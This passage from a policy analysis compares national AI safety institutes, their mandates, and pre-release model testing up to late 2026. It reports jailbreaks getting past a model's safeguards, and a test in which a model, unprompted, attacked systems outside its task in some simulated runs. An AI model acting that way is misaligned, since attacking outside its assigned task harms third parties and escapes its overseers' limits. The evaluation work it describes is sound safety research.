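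Kishida spoke seven weeks after the British launch, when the UK institute was still building its evaluation process. He could point to the institute's existence but had little evidence of how well it worked. His reasons are consistent with imitation. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the economy ministry's announcement of the opening, also presents the institute as a response to growing international interest in AI safety and lists cooperation with the American and British institutes among its main responsibilities.

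The agenda for the council's 25-minute meeting covered draft guidelines for businesses and the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework for generative AI that Japan had led through the G7 group of rich democracies. The summary of members' remarks in the minutes contains no debate about whether Japan should have a safety institute or what kind would suit it. Kishida announced the institute in his closing speech. Officials had surely discussed it elsewhere beforehand, and they may have weighed other designs there.

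Japan chose the institute's name before settling its tasks, as one would expect of a government that wanted an institute because others had one. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reported that the institute might accredit AI companies, whereas the British institute refused to certify anything. At the launch, the economy ministry left accreditation out of its list of tasks and still labelled the whole list provisional.

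However, Kishida's third reason allows a more favourable reading. If British and American experts are about to agree on how to test AI models, a country without a comparable team has nobody to send to the meeting. That is a sound reason to found an institute quickly, even if the British tests turn out to be poor. It is closer to the benefit of uniform infrastructure that Shipan and Volden describe than to admiration for a peer. Japan also had a position to defend, having just led the Hiroshima process. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, said at its first meeting with the ministries, on 29 February, that she wanted to learn from the countries that were furthest ahead and then have Japan lead. The institute already existed by then, so this learning could not have informed the decision to found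 it.

Kishida's appeal to two foreign institutes was also weaker than it sounds. In the cascade model, two adoptions are twice the evidence of one only if each government decided independently. The British and American governments had been in touch for months and timed their announcements to coincide. Each may have had good reasons of its own, but an outsider in December 2023 could not safely treat their decisions as independent evidence for the design. Neither government had published any results that could have supported the design instead.

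### Canada committed money first

On 7 April 2024, Canada's government promised C$50 million for an institute in a speech by the deputy prime minister on "Securing Canada's AI Advantage". The title places the institute within a programme for the domestic AI industry, where safety is one part of being competitive. This differs from Kishida's appeal to foreign counterparts and is closer to the British plan of April 2023, in which safety was meant to encourage the adoption of AI.

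The date of Canada's funding commitment suggests that allies mattered too. Less than a week earlier, Donelan had told TIME that several nations, which she did not name, were setting up institutes or considering it. Canada and Britain had a partnership on the science of AI safety by 20 May. Ottawa committed its money before that partnership and before the first British results, but it did not open the institute until November. In October, Araujo and colleagues still found no public news of its progress. The delay gave Canadian officials a better chance than the Japanese had to study British methods before hiring anyone. If Canada did learn from Britain, it probably did so during this period, and learned more about how to build an institute than whether to have one.

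### Singapore and South Korea at the second summit

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Araujo and colleagues observe that both of the first two summits brought news about safety institutes. Of the five governments here, the US made its announcement at Bletchley, Singapore and South Korea made theirs in the week of the Seoul summit, and Japan and Canada made theirs at other times. This clustering is consistent with pressure from allies but does not prove it.

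South Korea had the most obvious reason to announce an institute at the summit, because a co-host with no plan for one would have stood out. 유, 노 and colleagues, at the Korean research institute SPRI, write that the government made its plan official there, by which time Britain, the United States and Japan had founded institutes and agreed to cooperate. They describe Bletchley as the event that drew other countries into joint work on AI safety. They also describe rising concern about deepfakes, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, which gave South Korea a reason to want an institute whatever other countries did.

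South Korea announced its plan at most two days after the first British results came out. Governments prepare commitments of this kind weeks ahead, so South Korea almost certainly made its decision before the results were available. The same goes for Singapore.

In 2024, Singapore gave the title of AI Safety Institute to its Digital Trust Centre, which had existed at Nanyang Technological University since June 2022. The centre was almost a year old when Sunak announced the original taskforce and 17 months old when Britain launched its institute, so the organisation itself cannot be a copy of the British one. Araujo and colleagues report that the Singapore centre received $37 million in set-up funding in 2022 and that its current funding was unclear.

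Singapore may have copied the earlier institutes' role. Araujo and colleagues write that it redirected the Digital Trust Centre towards safety and evaluations on the institutes' model, but they lacked the information to say whether the centre had come to resemble those institutes. At the signing ceremony in April, Raimondo had predicted a global network of government-backed institutions that might include "other types of scientific organizations" besides safety institutes (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). The centre's new title was immediately useful because a university centre with the right designation would fit easily into such a network. Araujo and colleagues expected the centre to represent Singapore at the first meeting of the network that leaders agreed on in Seoul.

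Singapore may have been imitating Britain to get the label, or it may have seen no point in paying for a second centre. The timing is consistent with both explanations. Of these five governments, only Japan, Canada and South Korea created a new organisation after the British example, since Washington planned its institute in parallel and Singapore's already existed under another name.

### Could officials have learned in private?

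Governments can learn more from each other than what they publish, because officials of allied countries meet and talk by phone. Looking back on its first year, UK AISI said that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material, but that its evaluations still gave governments a basis for deciding when to intervene. A foreign ministry might have seen convincing evidence months before the public saw any.

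The objection largely fails for the United States and Japan, because British officials had so little to pass on. The UK institute did not exist when Washington made its plans, and the Taskforce was still recruiting. The institute had not finished building its evaluation process when Kishida spoke. British officials could have told their counterparts that good researchers were willing to join a government team and that companies were willing to talk to it. This was useful knowledge because it showed that such an institute was possible, but it did not show that the institute's tests worked.

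The objection is stronger for the three later decisions. British testers had started work by February, so by April and May they must have had findings that nobody outside had seen. Singapore was especially well placed to hear of them, because Britain had named Singapore's government as a partner on the day the UK institute opened. Canada and South Korea had several months to ask about the findings.

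Even so, those findings could have been about the danger of AI rather than about whether Britain's institute worked. If the British had told Ottawa that a leading model gave real help to hackers, Canadian officials would have had a better reason to want tests of their own, and this could have led them to an institute even if Britain's had been badly run. To learn that the design worked, they would have needed to hear that a test had led a company to fix something, or had given ministers information they could not have found otherwise. A government that had heard this could have said so in general terms without giving away a secret. Neither Kishida nor Raimondo did so when announcing their institutes, and the title of the Canadian speech points to industry. This is only weak evidence against private learning, because politicians leave out many true reasons.

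Formal agreements to share information came only after the American and Canadian commitments. Britain and the United States agreed to share information across all their institutes' work in April 2024, five months after the American announcement. Donelan told the UK Parliament that the two institutes were already aligning their scientific methods and would explore exchanges of staff. The Canadian partnership also came after Canada's promise. Governments can talk informally without an agreement, as they did for months before Bletchley, and such talks leave few public traces. Notes of those conversations could still settle individual cases. For Canada, they would have to show that someone asked before 7 April what the British tests had changed, and got an answer.

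## Which parts of the UK mandate did the new institutes take over?

Like the UK institute, the five later institutes were given no power to license, ban or delay an AI model. But their tasks differed a good deal, largely because each government chose a different kind of organisation as host. The table compares the institutes' mandates when they started work and, for South Korea, includes the law that followed.

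| Institute | Host | Legal basis | Tasks | Risks covered | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government announcement and policy paper | Evaluate advanced AI, research its safety, exchange information | Misuse, societal harms including bias, weak safeguards, loss of control | None over companies or releases |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce Department decision, to carry out an executive order | Test models, research safeguards, write guidelines, support other organisations | Near-term and long-term risks, including misuse and synthetic content | Guidelines, no regulatory powers |
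| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Joint decision of ten ministries and five public bodies | Survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods and standards, work with foreign institutes | Flexible: society, governance, AI systems, content and data | Advice to ministries |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Designation of an existing research centre | Research, with a new emphasis on safety and evaluations | Unclear in October 2024 | No regulatory powers |
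| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Government plan, later Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Research and analyse risks, cooperate with others, support domestic companies | Risks from the use of AI in general | Research role, no clear power to evaluate released systems |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, with the research organisation CIFAR | Funding commitment | Evaluations | No public details by October 2024 | No regulatory powers |

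The UK institute needed no act of Parliament, so Donelan told the chair of a Lords committee by letter that it was replacing the Taskforce (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). Other governments could also set up institutes without first passing a law, and South Korea passed one only after its institute had opened.

### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were part of their governments, relied on technical experts and concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to others. None had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues left Singapore and Canada out of the group for lack of information.

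The first wave of institutes had three functions, according to Araujo and colleagues, which were research, standards and cooperation. The research was mostly practical and looked at what models can do and how to make them safer. Work on standards turned this knowledge into guidelines for companies and other organisations. Cooperation meant linking governments, industry and scientists, for instance through the AI summits. Evaluations contributed to all three functions, since a test that researchers develop can later become part of a standard, and governments that use the same tests can compare their findings.

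Standards were not among the three core functions in the British founding document. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted government to support "greater standardisation" of evaluations, but Britain left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The American and Japanese institutes gave standards much more weight, and they can't have taken that emphasis from the British mandate.

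Japan fits the group less well than the other two. Araujo and colleagues write that the first institutes benefited from being small and free of complicated procedures. But ten ministries and five public bodies jointly founded the Japanese institute, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), and a council of ministries decides government policy for it. A year later, its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) described the institute as a "virtual organization" whose many partners and layers of governance made it hard to respond quickly. The report contrasted this with Britain, where a single ministry made both the policy and the technical decisions. Japan adopted the idea of an expert team, but not the short reporting line to the prime minister that Hogarth had.

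Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' lack of regulatory powers kept them out of political disputes and spared them administrative work. They also see a case for granting such powers, because an agency with both the experts and the power to regulate might write technically sounder rules.

Governments also have a reason to do without such powers that does not depend on Britain's example. Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presents the British, American and Singaporean bodies as responses to the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. Governments that face this dilemma may each decide to gather information first. Araujo and colleagues list the institutes' common traits but do not try to explain why the model spread, so their list can't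 show whether the later institutes took this trait from Britain.

### An American institute built around standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, ten months before the Bletchley summit, so the new institute was set up inside an agency that was already writing AI guidance for industry.

The American institute set itself three goals in its strategic vision of May 2024, which Araujo and colleagues quote: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support other organisations in the field. To advance the science, it planned to test models before release, much as the UK institute did. It also planned research on model security, safeguards and ways to detect AI-generated text, images or sound.

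NIST's influence on the US institute is clearest in the second goal. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidelines on the misuse of foundation models, which advise developers on which threats to prepare for, how to define an unacceptable level of risk, and how to protect a model from theft. The UK institute could tell ministers and a developer what it had found in a particular model, whereas an institute inside NIST could also offer guidance to the whole industry. Araujo and colleagues see such documents as the start of a process that NIST hoped would lead to domestic and international standards, though it had not set any for AI safety by October 2024.

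### Japan left the research to its partners

*AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (June 2024), the Japan AI Safety Institute's presentation of its role, states that "AISI is not an R&D organization", and the institute's later slides repeat the sentence. The institute was to carry out surveys, examine ways of evaluating AI, develop standards and guidance, and work with the British and American institutes. Its role did not include foundational safety research, which was one of the British institute's three functions.

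The statement was accurate, but Japan still did such research elsewhere. The government already had research bodies, and five public organisations became the institute's partners. One of them, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, develops techniques for evaluating data, models and complete AI systems, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). The host agency, IPA, promotes information technology and answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, so it was well placed to coordinate the work of others and explain it to companies. Araujo and colleagues expected Japan to use evaluations that other institutes had developed, while Britain and the United States worked on the tests themselves.

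The Japanese institute's early publications drew more on NIST's work than on the UK institute's. Officials began comparing Japan's business guidelines with the NIST framework in January 2024, a month before the Japanese institute opened, to check that the terms and concepts matched. The institute also translated the framework into Japanese and checked the wording with the American government. It then used the comparison to write guides to evaluating AI and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Kishida had named both the British and American institutes when he announced Japan's, but the American material was more useful for the everyday work of a body that wrote guidelines.

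Japan also left open the possibility of certifying AI systems, which Britain had ruled out. In June 2024, the Japanese institute's tasks included helping to consider what certification and accreditation of AI might look like. It later set up a working group on conformity assessment, the procedure for checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The institute was preparing for certification but was not issuing certificates itself.

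Since then the Japanese mandate has moved closer to the British one. In September 2025 the institute released a free software tool that helps businesses run the tests in its guides. That December the cabinet adopted a plan to strengthen the institute and named technical evaluation of AI models among its tasks. In March 2026 the institute said it would build an environment for independent evaluations and use it to study the misuse of frontier models. Its July 2026 presentation lists an "Evaluation & Research Team" and omits the sentence about R&D (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). That sentence is therefore good evidence of what Japan chose in 2024, but it no longer describes the institute.

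### A university in Singapore, a ministry in Canada

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre stayed at Nanyang Technological University under its new title and works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. A university has researchers and laboratories but no authority over companies, so the institute could hardly have become a regulator there.

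Singapore also took up a subject that was not among the four British priorities for early evaluations. In November 2024 it held an international red-teaming challenge on AI in different languages and cultures, and the Japan AI Safety Institute took part with Japanese universities. The subject matters in Singapore because the country has four official languages, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Tamil. The institute could choose this subject and still follow the British idea of a state-backed body that evaluates models.

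Canada divided the work between government and researchers. Its institute belongs to the ministry for innovation, science and economic development, and draws on CIFAR, which brings together scientists from different universities. Britain's science department built its own research team instead. The Canadian arrangement suits a country whose AI expertise is largely academic. However, Araujo and colleagues could list only one activity for the Canadian institute, which was evaluations. Ottawa's funding promise therefore shows that it wanted an institute, but gives very little indication of which British tasks it meant to include.

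### South Korea wrote its institute into law

South Korea placed its institute under ETRI, according to Wikipedia. The institute's Korean name literally translates as "AI Safety Research Institute", so research was part of its identity from the start, unlike in Japan. The institute also had an industrial purpose. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reports that the government shared its plans for the institute in October 2024, at the same committee meeting that approved a plan for cloud computing.

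Director Kim Myung-joo spoke of assessing and reducing the risks of AI when the South Korean institute opened in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. He also promised to help Korean companies deal with risks that "hinder their global competitiveness", according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The British founders hoped that safer AI would encourage people to adopt it, but they did not give their institute the task of helping British companies compete.

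South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, on 26 December 2024, combining 19 separate bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the act's effective date as 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented the institute as part of a system for promoting AI, alongside a national commission.

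Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, headed "AI Safety Institute" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text (2026), gives the institute a statutory role. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the law provides for the science minister to have an institute that researches and analyses AI safety risks and cooperates with others. The law confirmed an institute that already existed.

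A statutory role does not in itself give an institute regulatory power. The Act sets out companies' duties on transparency, safety and high-impact AI in a later chapter, and fines in another. High-impact AI includes systems for medical devices, nuclear facilities and loan decisions. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a paper from the American technology think tank ITIF, urges lawmakers to amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate systems after their release, monitor failures and publish its findings. This implies that the current article does not clearly authorise such work. The law's main benefit may therefore be permanence, because a minister can reorganise an institute based only on an announcement more easily than one written into an act of parliament.

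Japan passed an AI law in 2025. Its institute plans to give technical support to government investigations under that law, for example into deepfakes or copyright infringement. That role would be closer to enforcement than the British mandate was, although the institute would only help investigators and would not decide cases.

### Do the institutes duplicate existing standards bodies?

International organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already write technical standards. They have experts, established procedures and recognition from industry. Critics therefore ask why governments need new bodies for the same work. Araujo and colleagues add that overlapping organisations may create bureaucracy and leave nobody clearly responsible.

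The usual reply is that standards bodies are slow because they have to consult widely and reach agreement, while the most advanced AI models change within months. An institute can bring in specialists and tested methods, then let the standards body turn those methods into an agreed text. But close cooperation could slow down the institute as well.

Japan offers some evidence that this division of work is possible. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, members of its standards team serve as secretaries in the Japanese part of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Others have chaired the committees that drafted two national standards. They worked within the existing process rather than setting up a competing one. The American institute had less reason to compete because its host was a standards agency, and the UK institute promised from the start to work with existing organisations to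 avoid duplication.

Duplication can also occur within an institute's host organisation or between countries. NIST had a separate programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, that also planned model evaluations. Araujo and colleagues warn that each additional institute may contribute less if they all run similar general tests. They suggest that institutes specialise. Japan, for example, could work on governing computing power because of its role in the semiconductor industry, and Canada could concentrate on research. But specialisation makes it harder to share information, particularly if one institute only does research and another belongs to a regulator.

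Araujo and colleagues also argue that some redundancy is useful as an extra line of defence. This is convincing for evaluations, where a second team may find something the first missed, but less so for standards, because a company is worse off with two conflicting standards than with one.

### Did the focus on advanced models push out bias and fairness?

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that safety evaluations were too narrow. As Araujo and colleagues summarise the argument, developers can game red teaming and benchmarks, and these methods cover bias and fairness poorly. Testing a model on its own also reveals little about its effects in a particular setting. For example, a model that refuses to help build a weapon may still treat job applicants unfairly when an employer uses it to sort applications.

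The British mandate was broader than this criticism suggests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned early evaluations of privacy harms and systemic discrimination as well as bias. It expected to study some of these harms after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports. Its definition of AI safety covered social and economic harms as well as physical ones. A government that copied the British text faithfully would have included these harms in its own mandate.

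The critics had a stronger case about the institute's practice. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models that act on their own, and attempts to bypass safeguards. They did not include the planned assessments of bias or discrimination. Araujo and colleagues defend the priority on advanced models by arguing that these change unusually fast, while the agencies responsible for each sector can deal with many other effects of AI. This defence depends on those agencies having the necessary staff and powers. Araujo and colleagues also suggest that institutes publish their order of priorities, so that outsiders can see what has to wait and why.

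The Japan AI Safety Institute defines AI safety more broadly than its British counterpart, counting fairness, privacy, security and transparency as parts of it. Its publications include advice on data quality and a guide for companies that appoint a chief AI officer, and its working groups deal with robotics and health care. This wider scope slowed its work on the misuse of frontier models. In March 2026, more than two years after its launch, the institute was still planning the in-house capacity to evaluate such misuse. The British institute, which covered fewer subjects, had begun testing within months.

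Other critics, especially interest groups in the United States, complain that focusing on any kind of safety holds back innovation. The Japanese institute tries to address this concern by making innovation part of its purpose, and Kim tried to address it in South Korea by promising support for domestic companies.

### Which parts were choices?

Like the UK institute, the new institutes had state backing and no regulatory powers, although Singapore provided its backing through a university. Governments copied the UK institute's tasks more selectively. The United States added work on standards, Japan left out research, South Korea emphasised support for industry, and Singapore gave an existing centre a new direction.

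This looks more like learning than imitation, if learning means that a government selected parts to fit its needs. But the choice of host explains much of the selection. NIST would have worked on standards even if its officials had never studied the UK institute, and a university centre would have done research anyway. Japan's decision to leave R&D to other public bodies is better evidence of deliberate selection, because its institute stated the limit openly and had partners who could do the work.

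Japan's later move towards evaluations is harder to classify. In a March 2026 report, the Japan AI Safety Institute noted that the British and American institutes were evaluating models with private companies, and concluded that Japan needed to explore similar cooperation. The report cited no case in which the two institutes' tests had made a model safer.

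## Which institutes can test a model before its release?

The UK and US institutes have tested frontier models before release, but the public record shows no such tests by any other institute, including those in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. The UK and US institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can stop a release after a bad result. The UK institute's access is also less secure than it looks. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked two American developers to keep their newest models from the British testers until the US government had examined them. The White House dropped the request in October.

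### What happens in a pre-release test

Before a test, the institute and the developer agree on matters such as confidentiality, security and intellectual property. These agreements have no standard form. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes standards of access to frontier models as fragmented, with AI companies setting them ad hoc for different outsiders. A new institute therefore can't count on the terms that Britain negotiated.

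The developer then gives the testers access to the model. In the simplest form, testers send it prompts over a secure connection, as a paying customer would. This shows how the product behaves, but a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to help, and someone may later find a way round the refusal. To measure the underlying ability, testers need a version with weaker safeguards or none. Developers frequently give the US institute such versions, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

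Companies have reasons to limit testers' access to their models. A model without safeguards would be dangerous if stolen, and a tester who can examine a model's inner workings may learn trade secrets. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a paper that came out of a series of expert workshops, uses an "Access–Risk Matrix" to set out the risks of each type of access to closed models, which the public cannot download.

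The testers usually work against a deadline because the company is planning a launch. Some tests are lists of questions to which experts know the answers. In others, the model acts as an agent, using software tools to complete a job by itself, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Testers also try jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. In the United States, specialists from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and NIST's agreements allow tests in classified environments.

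After the tests, the institute tells the developer what it found. The developer decides whether to change anything, and it alone decides whether and when to release the model. The institute may also publish a report, which leaves out sensitive details and often appears after the launch.

This procedure can go wrong in several ways, most simply when the testers receive the model late. Suppose a company plans to launch in ten days, and the testers need a week to connect the model to their software and get it to perform well. That leaves three days for the tests. If they find nothing alarming, the model may be harmless, or they may have run out of time. The company may also keep training the model during those three days and then release a version that nobody outside the company has tested.

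Restricted access has a similar effect. Testers who see only the finished product can report that its safeguards held during a week of testing, but they can't tell a company or a minister what the model would do if the safeguards failed. Even with enough time and full access, the institute has no power to delay a launch. It has to persuade the company, or a minister who has other powers to use.

### Britain's access since 2023

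The "early or priority access" that Sunak announced in June 2023 took a long time to become routine. The UK institute said in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but Politico reported in April that many developers had still not shared their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. This was a convenient excuse for Meta, which had not shared its models, but it had some merit. Each developer might have to prepare the same model for two governments with different tests, and those governments had signed their agreement on joint testing only that month.

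By February 2026 the UK institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. It still had no legal right to see a model, and that autumn the US government showed how easily the arrangement could fail.

The problem became public early in September, when the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

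The reason, Politico reported, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the administration wanted to make American systems secure first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. De Zoete also wrote in his letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. His account and the official's can both be true if the US government finished testing Astra early enough to leave the institute some time.

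The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* adds that Narayan had lobbied for the change and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives.

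Narayan said that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name the others. Google had already announced Argon on 30 September and opened it to a restricted group of users, so his statement doesn't show that the institute saw it before anyone else outside the company. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

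Before 2026, the usual worry about the British design was that a company might refuse to cooperate. The September episode added a second worry, that a developer might trust the UK institute and still withhold a model because its own government had asked it to. This affects any institute that hopes to test American models from abroad, and most of the others have less to offer Washington in return than Britain does.

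### What the published tests found

The first full reports came from joint tests that the British and American institutes carried out in late 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several existing ones. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the report on Claude also covered safeguards. The institutes called their findings a partial assessment because they had limited time and resources.

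The table gives the cyber results. The American challenges were public exercises in which a model had to break into an insecure computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The British set mixed public and private tasks, and the British figures are for the tasks at what the institute called "cybersecurity apprentice" level.

| Model | Share of American challenges solved | Share of British apprentice-level tasks solved |
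|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
| o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 46%) |

The two institutes ranked the models differently. On the American challenges, o1 was clearly ahead of every model it was compared with, while on the British tasks it was well behind the best of them. Both results could be right, since the tasks were different. But if a government had seen only one set of results, its conclusion about o1 would have depended on which set it saw. This supports Araujo and colleagues' view that some duplication between institutes is useful as an extra line of defence.

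The finding on safeguards was clearer. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the tested version of Claude's safeguards in most cases. The report appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so customers were using it before they could read about the weakness.

By 2026 the models were far more capable. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited its release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. The UK institute published its own evaluation the same month and found that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's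 expert-level cyber tasks. No model had solved any of these tasks before April 2025.

The institute also ran the model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of the ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected organisation. Selected partners of Anthropic already had access to the model but the general public did not, so the British report, unlike the joint report on Claude, came early enough to inform a decision about general release.

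The UK institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra to see what it does unprompted as well as what it can do, The Next Web reported in September 2026. The institute ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests, switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Nobody had asked it to, and the systems it attacked were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. The tests were simulated and the public version of Astra has its filters switched on, so the 29.2 percent figure does not estimate how often customers will see such behaviour. The results do show a large difference between two generations of model, which the institute could find only because OpenAI had agreed to switch the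 filters off.

These reports describe what the models did but include little about what the companies changed as a result. The Economist reported one such change in February 2026. The UK institute had found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launching the model. This is the closest the public evidence comes to showing that the British design makes AI safer, which a government trying to learn from that design would want to know. It became public almost 15 months after the last of the five later institutes opened.

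### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, nine months after Raimondo announced the institute at Bletchley. It planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration" with the UK institute, according to a release from that month quoted by longform.social.

The US institute also sought help from Scale AI, a private company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Scale's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which the two would design new evaluations together. Developers of any size could then have Scale test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with institutes in several countries. This would help smaller developers, which may not have the staff to deal with several governments. Scale mentioned subjects such as mathematics, reasoning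 and coding, which are easier for a private company to test than weapons because they are less sensitive.

The agreements survived the change of president. In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier developer now takes part, though its list of five leaves out Meta. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but did not say how many took place before release. The US institute still had no permanent basis in law, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide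 one.

### The order of June 2026

Mythos Preview alarmed both officials in Washington and the technology industry. Donald Trump signed the order that followed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, and the White House has published the text. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as a reversal for a White House that had previously shown little interest in AI safety measures.

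Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government can choose those partners together.

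The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers three is still within the framework. The period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft provided for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology, would not qualify on that ground.

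The order gives the US institute no role by name. It requires the responsible departments to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but the NSA makes the decision about each model. In Britain, the specialist institute does the testing. The Americans already had a similar institute, but when a model frightened them, they turned first to an intelligence agency. This may reflect the NSA's expertise in cyberattacks, which were the order's main concern, more than any judgement on the institute.

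The agencies finished the framework on time in early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, and pointed out that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

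The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, the day after Narayan confirmed that Britain's access was back, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain therefore has a promise from Washington, but no published rule to cite if the administration changes its mind again.

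### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

The order expressly rules out mandatory licences for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first asked the company to pause the release, without success.

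Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI had planned a general launch, and in early July the administration agreed to a wider release.

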